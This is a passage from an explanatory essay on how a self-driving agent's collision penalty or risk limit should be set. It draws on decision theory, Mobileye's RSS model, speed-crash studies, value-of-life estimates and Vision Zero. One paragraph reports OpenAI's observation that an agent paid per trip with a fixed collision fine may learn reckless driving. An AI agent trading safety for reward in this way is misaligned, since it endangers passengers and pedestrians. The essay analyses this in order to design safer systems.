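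Huemer's main example is criminal justice. If courts may never risk punishing an innocent person, they can never punish anyone, because guilt is never certain. If they convict on less than certainty, they will almost certainly punish some innocent people over many trials. A designer who approves a driving policy for a whole fleet is in much the same position, because each trip is very unlikely to end in a crash, but over enough trips, some almost certainly will.

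Huemer's own solution is to make the weight finite. If an act is certain to involve doing the forbidden thing, a weight W counts against it, and if the probability is p, the weight is p × W. In driving, W is the collision penalty. Huemer says W can be very large, so that only extreme circumstances outweigh it.

Lee-Stronach argues that absolutists don't have to accept this, because critics have read too much into absolute prohibitions by assuming one particular way of turning them into numbers. A theory can drop the continuity axiom and still rank risky acts consistently.

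### Safety first, speed second

Smith takes a version of this approach from Lee-Stronach. Each option gets two scores, and the second matters only if two options tie on the first, just as the second letter of a word affects alphabetical order only when the first letters match. This method correctly selects the medicine with the lowest probability of death from the three, without using an infinite number. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* proposes a similar method for decisions about severe environmental harm.

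For a driving agent, the first score would be the probability of avoiding a collision and the second would be the reward. The options in the example trip then rank, from best to worst, as parked, slow, medium and fast. This removes the ties, but the car still stays parked.

Smith describes the same difficulty for human drivers. Suppose a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend has a one in ten million chance of killing someone. A rule that gives life strict priority forbids the drive, no matter how many headaches it could cure.

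A designer can exclude parking by requiring the car to complete the trip. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) considers agents that must reach a goal but might get permanently stuck in a dead end. If the agent cannot be sure of avoiding dead ends and each one costs infinity, every policy has infinite expected cost. The paper proposes either using a finite penalty or having the agent maximise its probability of reaching the goal, with cost used only to choose among equally reliable policies. If a collision is the dead end in the example trip, the second rule selects slow driving, which completes the trip 99.99% of the time, and ranks parking last because a parked car never arrives.

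But under this rule, the benefit of driving faster almost never affects the choice. Suppose the car could also crawl, with a reward of 0.1 and a collision probability of 0.000099. The agent would crawl rather than drive slowly, giving up 7.9 in reward per trip to prevent one collision in a million trips. The safest speed may be somewhat higher if cars that crawl get hit from behind more often, but the agent would still choose it even if a slightly riskier speed saved everyone an hour.

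### Ignoring small risks

Most people would make the short drive for painkillers, and many philosophers think doing so is permissible. Smith therefore considers treating sufficiently small risks as zero. With a threshold of 0.0002 in the example trip, slow driving counts as riskless, but medium and fast driving do not. Slow driving is then considered as safe as parking, and it is the better choice because it earns more reward.

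The choice of speed depends heavily on where the designer puts the threshold. At 0.002, all three speeds count as riskless, so the car drives at whichever speed earns the most. That is the fast one, even though a fast car crashes 13 times as often as a slow car.

Repetition is a further problem. If a car makes 10,000 slow trips, each with an independent collision probability of 0.0001, the probability of at least one collision is

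1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each making ten trips a day, would reach this number in one day. After 50,000 trips, the probability is more than 99%. The agent counts none of this risk because the risk of each trip is below the threshold.

Huemer uses such cases to show that thresholds conflict with a plausible principle. If each of two acts is acceptable whether or not a person does the other, then doing both should be acceptable. With a threshold of 0.00015, one slow trip is acceptable, but two together are not.

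The designer could instead apply the threshold to the whole series of trips. To keep the probability of any collision in 10,000 trips below 0.0002, each trip would need a collision probability below about 0.00000002, which is 5,000 times safer than slow driving. Huemer makes this objection using criminal trials, where the probability of at least one wrongful conviction exceeds the threshold after enough cases, even under an extremely cautious standard of proof.

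He also asks whose acts should count towards the total. If other people's acts count, a car might have to stop today because of risks that other cars took yesterday. If they don't, the permitted risk depends on how the fleet is organised, and an operator could double its allowance by splitting into two companies.

A different threshold would limit the risk to each individual. Huemer shows that this can give absurd results when the victims are random. In his example, a soldier can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Under a 10% limit, the soldier may destroy a city but may not shoot the man. Similarly, a fleet of cars could keep the risk to each of millions of pedestrians within any such limit and still be almost certain to hit somebody.

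Smith also objects that the result can depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. For example, someone might hand over one of ten million pills that look alike, nearly all of them painkillers, when the threshold is one in five million. If one pill is poisoned, the risk of handing it over is one in ten million, which is below the threshold. If ten are poisoned, the total risk is one in a million, which is too high. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each outcome is again below the threshold.

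Driving software routinely divides outcomes this way. An agent that acts ten times a second makes 6,000 decisions on a ten-minute trip. If risk is spread evenly, each decision in fast driving has a collision probability of about 0.0000002. A threshold that looks strict for a whole trip would exclude almost nothing if the designer applied it to single decisions.

As Smith describes it, Lee-Stronach's remedy is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less likely than the most likely outcome. This ensures that the agent never ignores every possible outcome, but Smith shows that dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the answer.

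Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, where an abnormal outcome is one that would need special explanation. If a sober driver in a sound car has a fatal accident on a short trip, something unusual must have happened, such as a brake failure or a person running into the road. Handing over a poisoned pill from a pile known to contain some needs no special explanation, even if each pill is treated as a separate outcome. Under this standard, a person may make the short drive but may not hand over a pill.

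This solves the problem of division, but it makes repetition harder to account for. In Smith's system, an outcome that can happen in several ways is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of those ways. A collision somewhere in 10,000 trips is therefore as abnormal as the least abnormal collision on any one trip. If the operator may ignore each of those collisions, it may also ignore the 63% chance that at least one will happen. That standard may be reasonable for one person deciding whether to drive to a pharmacy, but it is a poor one for a company that runs a fleet.

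### Forbidding only the collisions the car causes

Some absolutists narrow the prohibition instead. The doctrine of double effect, for example, can absolutely forbid intentional harm to innocent people while sometimes allowing harm that a person foresees but does not intend. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues narrow it according to who is responsible for the harm. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye, aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others, but it does not promise that the car will never be in one.

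The model is based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Its five rules are that a driver must not hit another car from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on the right of way, must take care where visibility is limited, and must avoid any accident they can avoid without causing another.

The rule about hitting a car from behind shows how the mathematics works. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The car behind may speed up during its response time and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. The smallest safe gap is

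d = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2 × b) − u² / (2 × B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, b is its minimum braking rate, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car's expected maximum braking rate is 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 56.5 metres. When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake until it is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than the expected maximum.

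The designer now chooses how much risk to accept by setting B. If the front car brakes harder than B, the proof no longer holds and the cars may collide. A larger B covers more cases but requires longer gaps. If B is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, which raises the gap in this example to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would not allow normal traffic, and they want regulators to set reasonable values. Their rule accepts a small risk that the front car will brake harder than expected so that cars can follow one another at a practical distance.

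*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that cars following the RSS model do not collide, but the proof covers only movement along the road. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. It also notes that RSS states its rules as equations of motion, so anyone who wants to derive their logical consequences must first translate them into formal logic.

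Assigning blame can also be difficult. Under RSS, responsibility depends on how each car responded after the situation became dangerous. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) shows that once the model includes delays, the two cars may identify different moments as the start of the danger. It also isn't obvious that every accident has such a moment.

The guarantee also covers only the car's decisions, and a car can follow every rule and still fail to detect a pedestrian. For sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their estimate for human drivers. If the car is to blame for what it fails to detect, every way of driving has some probability of a blameworthy collision, so an infinite penalty for those collisions alone would still keep the car parked.

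Suppose, though, that the sensors are perfect, that all three speeds in the example trip comply with RSS, and that other drivers cause every collision. A prohibition on blameworthy collisions then allows all three speeds, and the car drives fast because that earns the most reward. The rule about avoiding accidents helps once a particular crash is about to happen, but it doesn't specify how much the car should slow down beforehand to make such crashes less likely. To settle that, the designer still has to set a finite penalty for collisions caused by others, or limit how often they may happen.

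## What drivers' choice of speed shows about accepted risk

Human drivers face much the same choice as the agent in the example trip. Driving faster gets them there sooner but makes a crash more likely, and very few stay at home or drive extremely slowly to avoid that risk. If drivers understand the risk and choose their speed according to their own preferences, a designer could infer from that speed how bad they consider a crash compared with lost time, and set the collision penalty to match.

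At best, drivers' speeds show accepted risk, which is the risk people actually take. This may be higher or lower than acceptable risk, which is the risk it is right or permitted to impose.

### How crashes increase with speed

Traffic researchers commonly use two formulas for this. Nilsson's thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (2004), presents the power model:

crashes after = crashes before × (new speed / old speed)^n

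Speed here means the average speed of traffic on a road. Nilsson based the exponent n on the laws of physics, as Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) explain in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*. The exponent is 2 for all accidents with injuries, 3 for those with serious or fatal injuries, and 4 for fatal accidents. Deaths rise faster than fatal accidents because a faster crash is more likely to kill several people. Nilsson's formula for deaths therefore uses an exponent of 4 for the first death in each fatal accident and 8 for any further deaths. On a road with 100 fatal accidents and 110 deaths a year, a 10% increase in speed would raise these numbers to about 146 and 168.

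Later work suggested that the exponent differs between roads. An earlier paper by Elvik cites lower exponents for urban and residential roads than for motorways and rural roads, which suggests that the effect of a given percentage change depends on the starting speed. The exponential model allows for this:

crashes after = crashes before × e^(β × (new speed − old speed))

In the power model, slowing from 90 to 60 km/h has the same effect as slowing from 30 to 20, because both cut speed by a third. In the exponential model, only the difference in km/h matters. With current estimates for deaths, the power model gives 89% fewer deaths in both cases. The exponential model gives 91% fewer for slowing from 90 to 60 and 55% fewer for slowing from 30 to 20.

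| | Deaths | Injury accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent n in the power model | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Effect of 10% lower speed | −44% | −34% |
| Coefficient β in the exponential model, per km/h | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Effect of 10 km/h lower speed | −55% | −45% |

Elvik and colleagues obtained these values from 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury accidents, drawn from studies in 13 countries. They used only estimates based on changes in speed limits or enforcement. Speed humps also slow traffic, but they change the road itself, so they could reduce crashes in other ways.

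Both models fit the data very well, but the exponents are uncertain. A simple weighted average of the estimates for deaths gives 4.4 instead of 5.5. The 5.5 comes from roads with starting speeds of 95 km/h or less, because the estimates at the highest speeds implausibly implied that slowing from 125 to 95 km/h would prevent almost all deaths. For injury accidents, Elvik's previous analysis found an exponent of only about 2.1. Elvik and colleagues suggest that newer safety equipment may have strengthened the relationship. With electronic stability control and brake assistance, a driver may now avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, whereas an older car would have crashed at both speeds.

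A designer also needs to know whether the relationship holds for a single car. Elvik and colleagues reanalysed three Australian studies that compared the speeds of cars in crashes with those of other cars. The relationship had the same shape as for whole roads but was perhaps slightly weaker. These studies did not control for differences between drivers, so some of the effect may come from fast drivers taking other risks too. All the data come from human drivers, so the exponent could be different for software that reacts faster or has poorer perception.

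### A model of the best speed

Suppose a car has to make a trip and can choose only its speed, v. An hour of travel time costs w, so each kilometre costs w/v in time. If crashes follow the power model, the probability of a crash on each kilometre is c × v^n, where c depends on the car and the road. With a collision penalty of K, the total cost per kilometre is

w/v + K × c × v^n

At higher speeds the time cost falls and the crash cost rises. The total is lowest where a small change in speed changes both by the same amount:

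w/v² = n × K × c × v^(n−1)

Multiplying both sides by v² and rearranging gives the best speed:

v^(n+1) = w / (n × K × c)

With n = 4, the best speed is inversely proportional to the fifth root of the penalty. Halving the speed therefore takes a penalty 2^5 = 32 times as large, and cuts the crash risk per kilometre by a factor of 2^4 = 16. Doubling the penalty slows the car by only 13% but cuts its crash risk per kilometre by 43%.

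The next table uses invented numbers. An hour costs 20, and at 80 km/h the car crashes once every 500,000 km.

| Penalty K | Best speed | Average distance between crashes | Time for a 10 km trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31,250 | 80 km/h | 500,000 km | 7.5 minutes |
| 1 million | 40 km/h | 8 million km | 15 minutes |
| 32 million | 20 km/h | 128 million km | 30 minutes |
| 1.024 billion | 10 km/h | About 2 billion km | 1 hour |

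With any finite collision penalty, the best speed and the crash risk are both above zero. The best speed approaches zero only as the penalty goes to infinity.

If the car is allowed to stay parked, it stops driving at a finite penalty. With n = 4, the expected crash cost at the best speed is always a quarter of the time cost, so each kilometre costs 1.25 × w/v in total. If a kilometre of travel is worth 1, the trip is no longer worthwhile once the best speed falls below 25 km/h, which happens at a penalty of about 10.5 million. In the example trip, the car stops driving at a penalty of 80,000.

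The exponential model gives slightly different numbers. With the coefficient for deaths, reducing the best speed from 80 to 40 km/h requires a penalty about 98 times as large, but going from 40 to 20 km/h requires only a further factor of 20. The risk per kilometre never falls below c, however slowly the car moves. The studies that Elvik and colleagues used had average speeds from just under 50 to just over 120 km/h, so they provide little evidence about which model is right at very low speeds.

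An observer who knows the speed can also work backwards to the penalty:

K = (w/v) / (n × p)

where p is the crash probability per kilometre at that speed. A driver who chooses 80 km/h under the conditions in the table behaves as if a crash cost 31,250. If n is 5.5 instead of 4, the same speed implies a penalty of about 22,700. Economists have used this kind of reasoning to estimate how much money people will give up to avoid a risk of death.

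### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount people or governments pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* gives the example of 10,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so one of them is expected to die. If each would pay $900 to remove the risk, the value of a statistical life is the $9 million they would pay in total.

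The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. That corresponds to paying $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the increase since then reflects changes in prices and real incomes.

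The figure comes from wages rather than driving. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) averages nine studies of how much more employers pay for dangerous work. It stresses that the figure measures the value of reducing risk, not the value of life itself. It also warns against using a constant value for large risks, because people cannot keep paying in proportion to the risk once the amount is a substantial part of their income. Someone who would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death could not pay $7.1 million to avoid a risk of one half. A fixed collision penalty has no such limit, so the agent treats a 50% chance of a crash as exactly 5,000 times as bad as a 1 in 10,000 chance.

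### When US states raised their speed limits

In 1974, Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph (89 km/h) to save fuel. In 1987, it allowed states to raise the limit to 65 mph (105 km/h) on rural interstates, the main long-distance highways outside cities, and forty states did so immediately. Economists could not have changed speed limits themselves, so the new law gave them a natural experiment.

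*Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) compares 21 states that raised their speed limit with seven that kept the old one. Raising the limit increased average speeds by about 2.5 mph, or 4%, and death rates by about 35%. The power model with an exponent of 5.5 gives a smaller increase in death rates, 24%, for the same change in speed.

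Travellers saved about 125,000 hours, or about 14 years, for each additional death. That is probably less time than most of the victims would otherwise have gone on to live. At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, the time saved was worth about $1.54 million in 1997 dollars.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat the $1.54 million as an upper bound on the value of a statistical life in the states that chose the higher speed. A state that valued preventing a death at more than that would have kept the old speed limit rather than accept one more death in return for $1.54 million worth of time.

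This reasoning depends on two assumptions, which Ashenfelter and Greenstone set out in a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004). The assumptions are that lawmakers knew roughly how many more deaths the higher limit would cause, and that their decisions reflected the preferences of typical drivers and voters. As support, they cite a widely circulated 1984 report on the effects of speed limits and note that none of the states later reversed its decision. This evidence is fairly weak, because a state may keep a popular law without having weighed its effects carefully.

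Researchers cannot simply compare speeds and deaths, because drivers slow down in bad weather and on dangerous roads. In the companion paper's raw data, the two were almost unrelated. Ashenfelter and Greenstone therefore looked only at the changes in speed caused by the new limit, and found a clear relationship. Their estimates for individual states ranged from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, but were so imprecise that this spread could be due to chance alone.

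### Who pays for faster driving

Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, separated the costs that drivers bear themselves from those they impose on others. He studied speed limit increases in California, Oregon and Washington in 1987 and 1996, comparing roads where the limit went up with similar roads in the same state where it did not. For pollution and health, he compared areas close to the affected highways with areas farther away.

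Increasing the speed limit by 10 mph raised actual speeds by 3 to 4 mph and led to 9–15% more accidents and 34–60% more fatal accidents. Carbon monoxide levels near the highways rose by 14–24%, and fetal deaths in the last three months of pregnancy rose by about 9%. The costs to society were two to seven times the benefits, depending mainly on the value placed on travel time and on the health effects of pollution.

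He also calculated how low the value of a statistical life would have to be for the 1987 increase to pay. The answer depends on which costs are included:

| Costs included | Highest value at which faster driving pays (millions of 2006 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Fatal accidents only | 5.08 |
| Also non-fatal accidents | 3.70 |
| Also fuel and climate damage | 2.78 |
| Also fetal and infant health | 1.96 |
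| Also adult health | 0.87 |
| Only the driver's own costs | 6.02 |

The US Environmental Protection Agency's value was about $7.4 million in the same dollars. This is higher than every figure in the table, so a driver who shared the agency's valuation would not have gained from going faster. But people differ in how they value time and risk, and van Benthem concludes that many drivers did gain. This conclusion is sensitive to the value of time. With the Department of Transportation's lower values for personal travel, the threshold for drivers fell from $6.02 million to $2.36 million.

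The gap between private and social costs matters more for a designer than either cost alone. Van Benthem assumes that a driver in a two-car crash bears half the cost on average, and that a driver who kills a pedestrian bears none of it. In the speed model with n = 4, a driver who counts only half the harm of a crash goes about 15% faster than one who counts all of it, and crashes about 74% more often per kilometre. A penalty copied from this driver's speed would leave out the other half of the harm.

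Van Benthem estimates that the best limit for these highways was somewhat below 55 mph. Because today's cars are cleaner, he expects that raising the limit from 55 to 65 mph would now add little pollution. Both studies could overstate the deaths from higher limits if police or traffic moved away from more dangerous roads. Those roads would then become safer, which would make the interstates look worse by comparison.

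### Convenience against lives

Speed limits also appear in a philosophical argument about whether small benefits to many people can outweigh a death. Suppose a huge number of people have mild headaches that will end if somebody kills an innocent person. Most people think no number of headaches could justify the killing. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that their views about road traffic commit them to accepting a very similar trade-off.

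A national speed limit of 50 mph in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, and the main benefit of higher limits is convenience. Yet most people believe the government has no duty to impose a limit that low, a view Norcross calls "lives for convenience". Anyone who accepts this view but rejects the headache case needs to find a morally important difference between the two.

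Norcross considers eight possible differences and rejects them all. One proposed difference is that nobody can say which victims would have lived under a lower speed limit. In reply, he compares two governors who want to kill the last survivors of a disaster in New York. The first governor has the survivors identified and shot. The second bombs the city without finding out who they are, which is no better.

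Another possible difference is that people choose the risk by using the roads, though not everyone at risk from traffic has a real choice. Children travel without having much say in it, many adults have no other way to reach shops or doctors, and some victims of traffic pollution may never go near a car. Voting for the governments that set the speed limits is also weak evidence of consent, since only about 39% of eligible voters took part in the 1994 congressional elections.

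Uncertainty about whether anyone will die doesn't distinguish a higher speed limit from the headache case either. The higher limit might kill nobody, but this is very unlikely. Norcross imagines replacing the killing in the headache case with firing a revolver at the victim, with all but one of its thousand chambers loaded. The victim now has a small chance of survival, but firing the revolver seems no more acceptable than the original killing.

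The most familiar objection is that raising a speed limit only lets people die, or causes deaths that nobody intends. Norcross replies that even if killing is worse than letting die, it cannot be infinitely worse. Otherwise it would be wrong to kill one person even to save everyone on Earth, including that person. If killing is, for example, 100 times worse, a benefit large enough to justify letting 100 people die would also justify killing one.

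Norcross points out that if we have a duty to impose the 50 mph limit, as some readers respond, the same argument applies to limits of 40 and 30 mph, and eventually to banning private cars, which very few people would accept. In the speed model, likewise, someone who thinks the penalty should never allow convenience to outweigh a life has no reason to stop lowering the speed at any particular value above zero.

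Norcross puts the argument in terms of risk in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998). Most people would rather have one person die than have five million people each face a one in a million risk of death, since those risks add up to five expected deaths. Many people would also take a one in a million risk of death to avoid a day-long headache. If one death is better than five million such risks, and the risks are better than five million headaches, then one death is better than five million headaches.

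The argument is strong against anyone who gives life absolute priority and also wants to drive. It is weaker as support for the headache case, because Norcross mostly tests the differences one at a time. Road users take turns creating and facing risk, most of them benefit over a lifetime, and nobody picks out a victim in advance. These features might matter together even if none is enough alone. Norcross tests one combination, intentionally killing someone versus unintentionally letting people die, but not this one. A designer doesn't need to settle the headache case to conclude that people who permit ordinary driving cannot consistently demand an infinite penalty for collisions.

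### Whether drivers weigh risk at all

Inferring a penalty from drivers' speed assumes that they know how likely a crash is. The Department of Transportation notes that people may overestimate or underestimate the probability of a fatal risk, because they lack information or find such risks hard to analyse. Experience teaches drivers little about this probability because crashes are rare. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year and crashes once every 500,000 km will have one crash in about 33 years.

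A driver who thinks crashes are a quarter as likely as they really are will drive as if the penalty were a quarter as large. In the speed model with n = 4, that makes the driver about 32% faster. An observer who knows the true risk would conclude that the driver cares little about crashing, when the driver cares a good deal but underestimates the risk.

Some psychologists doubt that drivers make this kind of calculation. In the 1970s, Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed the zero-risk theory, which holds that drivers feel no risk most of the time. Drivers learn which speeds and distances feel comfortable and keep to these safety margins out of habit. When a margin becomes too small, they feel at risk and slow down or leave more space. Their early fears fade because most trips go well, and they can end up driving faster because they are in a hurry or enjoy speed. Crashes still happen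 because a comfortable margin may be too small for a rare event, such as a child running into the road.

Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, from the early 1980s, is almost the opposite. Wilde proposed that drivers constantly notice some risk and compare it with the level they are willing to accept, much as a thermostat compares a room's temperature with its setting. When driving feels safer than this target, they take more risk, and when it feels more dangerous, they take less. Safety measures that do not change the target would therefore have no lasting effect on the overall accident rate.

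Ashenfelter and Greenstone's finding that drivers slow down on dangerous roads fits both theories, and also the idea that drivers weigh time against risk. Strict homeostasis is harder to reconcile with the studies of lower speed limits. In the data Elvik and colleagues collected, a lower average speed nearly always came with fewer deaths or injury accidents. But Wilde's claim is about a whole population, and these studies counted accidents on particular roads, so drivers might have taken more risk elsewhere.

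Which theory is right determines what a designer could copy from human drivers. If drivers weigh costs, a designer could calculate a collision penalty from their speed. If Wilde is right, their accident rate reflects the level of risk they aim for, which is more like the risk limit d. If Näätänen and Summala are right, drivers keep to certain distances and speeds, similar to the safe gaps in Mobileye's RSS model, and a penalty calculated from their speed would describe a tradeoff they don't make.

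Wilde thought that the level of risk people aim for depends on the advantages and disadvantages they see in cautious and risky behaviour. Even if drivers do not weigh risk themselves, a government may do it for them, because setting a speed limit means choosing between saving time and improving safety, whether or not the government calculates the result.

### From accepted risk to acceptable risk

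Even if drivers knew the risks exactly and chose their speed carefully, their choice would show only how much risk they accept for themselves and impose on others, who may have good reason to object. In Van Benthem's results, for example, the drivers who saved time on rural highways were often not the people who breathed the additional pollution. *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, an analysis of 526 estimates from 115 studies, concludes that society needs speed limits because drivers who choose freely are unlikely to arrive at the best outcome.

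People also disagree about whether adding up costs and benefits is the right test. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits because serious injuries make it hard for people to pursue almost any aim in life. He therefore defends safety rules that require more precaution than a cost-benefit comparison would justify, and notes that American health and safety law contains many of them.

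In *Pricelessness and Life* (2005), Keating accepts that people must trade lives against other goods, even "mere convenience", although society is also committed to the ideal that life has no price. In the speed model, his view would support a penalty higher than the one that minimizes total costs, but still finite. His view gives no formula for how much higher.

This issue is more serious for an automated car than for a human driver, because the company that chooses the penalty is usually not in the car, and its choice affects passengers and pedestrians on every trip the fleet makes. The risk that drivers accept is useful evidence of what people will tolerate, but the fact that people already drive past a village at 80 km/h does not show that it is acceptable for a company to have thousands of cars do the same. Official risk limits or a money value for crashes can also serve as starting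 points for choosing the penalty.

### Vision Zero

Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, a road safety policy with the long-term aim that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Its supporters reject the idea that faster travel can compensate for deaths, and they hold the people who design and run the road system mainly responsible for preventing those deaths.

The policy allows for some collisions, because people make mistakes, but roads and vehicles should keep the force of a crash low enough for people to survive. Claes Tingvall and Narelle Haworth, who described the approach in 1999, proposed a maximum of 30 km/h where cars might hit pedestrians, 50 km/h where they might hit each other from the side, and 70 km/h where they might collide head-on. Where none of these crashes can happen, for example because a barrier separates the two directions, cars may travel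 at 100 km/h or more.

Deaths are much rarer at these speeds but can still happen. Elvik and colleagues' estimates imply that slowing traffic from 50 to 30 km/h would reduce deaths by 94% in the power model and 80% in the exponential model. Slowing it further to 20 km/h would prevent 89% of the remaining deaths in the power model and 55% in the exponential model. A government that chooses 30 km/h over 20 therefore accepts some risk so that people can travel faster, even if it never puts a price on a life.

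Some of the tradeoff also involves spending money instead of travel time. A barrier between lanes can make a road safer without slowing anyone down, but a government has to decide which roads get one first, and traffic keeps using the others in the meantime. Elvik and colleagues report that Sweden lowered the limit on rural two-lane roads from 90 to 80 km/h and raised it on some other roads. On a two-lane road without a barrier, 80 km/h is still above the 70 km/h that Tingvall and Haworth proposed for places where head-on crashes are possible.

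Vision Zero does change how people use the tradeoff. A government that minimises total costs can decide that some number of deaths is right and stop trying to reduce it. Under Vision Zero, any remaining death is a reason to look for further improvements, so the accepted risk should keep falling as roads and cars get better.

A designer can copy the speed limits set for drivers by forbidding the agent to exceed 30 km/h where pedestrians might step into the road. This hard constraint limits how severe most collisions with pedestrians can be and still lets the car make its trip. The agent then needs a penalty or a risk limit only for the remaining choices, such as whether to pass a school gate at 30 km/h or 20 km/h.

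## Why a fixed penalty does not fix the crash rate

A collision penalty sets how much reward the agent loses when the car crashes. How often the car crashes also depends on everything else that affects the agent's choices, such as how dangerous the traffic is, how well the car brakes and how much reward a trip brings. If one of these changes while the penalty stays the same, the crash rate can change too, sometimes in a direction the designer would not expect.

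### One penalty in four sets of conditions

In the example trip with K = 9,000, driving slowly has the highest expected return, so the car crashes on one trip in 10,000. The next table changes one thing at a time and keeps the penalty at 9,000.

| Conditions | Parked | Slow | Medium | Fast | Best option | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.1 | 6.3 | −1.7 | Slow | 0.0001 |
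| Traffic ten times as dangerous | 0 | −1 | −18 | −107 | Parked | 0 |
| Car ten times as safe at every speed | 0 | 7.91 | 8.73 | 8.83 | Fast | 0.00013 |
| Trip rewards doubled | 0 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 8.3 | Medium | 0.0003 |

In the dangerous traffic, even a slow trip has an expected penalty of 9, which is more than its reward of 8, so the car stays parked. The safer car drives fast and crashes 30% more often than the original car. When rewards double, the car moves up to medium speed and its crash rate triples.

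All three results follow from one rule. Multiplying every collision probability by m affects the agent's choice in the same way as multiplying the penalty by m, and multiplying every reward by s is equivalent to dividing the penalty by s. The agent therefore chooses as if conditions were unchanged and the penalty were K × m / s. This effective penalty is 90,000 in the dangerous traffic, above the 80,000 at which parking becomes best. It is 900 in the safer car, below the 1,000 at which fast driving becomes best, and 4,500 with doubled rewards, just below the 5,000 at which medium speed becomes better than slow.

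Between these switching points, the agent doesn't react to danger. In traffic eight times as dangerous, a slow trip still returns 0.8, so the car keeps driving slowly and crashes eight times as often. In traffic nine times as dangerous, it stays parked. As the traffic gets worse, the crash rate climbs from 0.0001 to almost 0.0009 and then drops to zero.

These results assume that the agent trains in the new conditions or can recognise them. A policy trained only in ordinary traffic would keep driving slowly in the dangerous traffic and crash ten times as often. A risk limit would not prevent this either. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and violate it in use, but add that requirements enforced through penalties do not necessarily generalise any better.

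If the agent does adapt, a risk limit of 0.0001 collisions per trip leads to quite different behaviour from the penalty. When rewards double, the car still drives slowly. In the dangerous traffic, it can make one slow trip in ten and stay parked for the rest. In the safer car, the best plan is to drive fast on 70% of trips and at medium speed on the others, which averages exactly the limit. The limit stops the crash rate from rising, but it also lets the agent trade all of the car's added safety for speed.

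### A taxi paid by the trip

OpenAI made a similar argument using the example of a car that earns a fee for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fee is high enough and the fine never changes, the agent may have little incentive to avoid collisions, as long as it can still complete its trips. Reckless driving may even be the better strategy. OpenAI reported that it had seen this before in agents trained without constraints.

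The same thing happens in the example trip if the rewards are large enough. With all rewards multiplied by ten and K still at 9,000, fast driving returns 88.3 and medium driving returns 87.3, so the car drives fast and crashes 13 times as often as it did with the original rewards.

The effect of extra reward, however, depends on how it varies with speed. Suppose the car gets a bonus of 10 for any trip, fast or slow. The differences in expected reward between the three speeds stay the same, so the car still drives slowly. The only change is that it sets off in worse conditions, because parking becomes the best choice when traffic is more than 20 times as dangerous, up from about nine times. A flat bonus does encourage speed when an episode covers a whole working day, since a faster car then completes more trips.

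These problems would not be serious if designers could calculate the right penalty for each situation, but they cannot check it before training, as Ray and colleagues observed. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that the right penalty for a real car depends on how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the designer doesn't know these probabilities.

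A penalty that works for one task may also fail on the next. Ray and colleagues expect safety requirements to transfer more easily when the designer keeps them separate from the task. A cost for striking a human makes sense whatever a factory robot is building, but a reward for assembling one product is little help in teaching the robot to assemble another. They also discuss the criticism that someone still has to define the cost correctly. If the definition leaves out a kind of harm, limiting the cost won't prevent that harm.

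### Risk limits that match no penalty

Some risk limits have no matching penalty, even when conditions never change and the designer knows them exactly. With a limit of 0.0002 in the example trip, the best plan is to take slow and medium trips half the time each, which earns 8.5 on average.

No value of K gives this plan a higher return than every other plan. When K is below 5,000, driving at medium speed has a higher return than driving slowly, so including slow trips lowers the return. Above 5,000, driving slowly has the higher return. At 5,000, both speeds and every mixture of them have a return of 7.5, so an agent trained with this penalty might learn any of them. Its collision probability could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.0003, and its return would be no higher at 0.0002 than elsewhere in that range.

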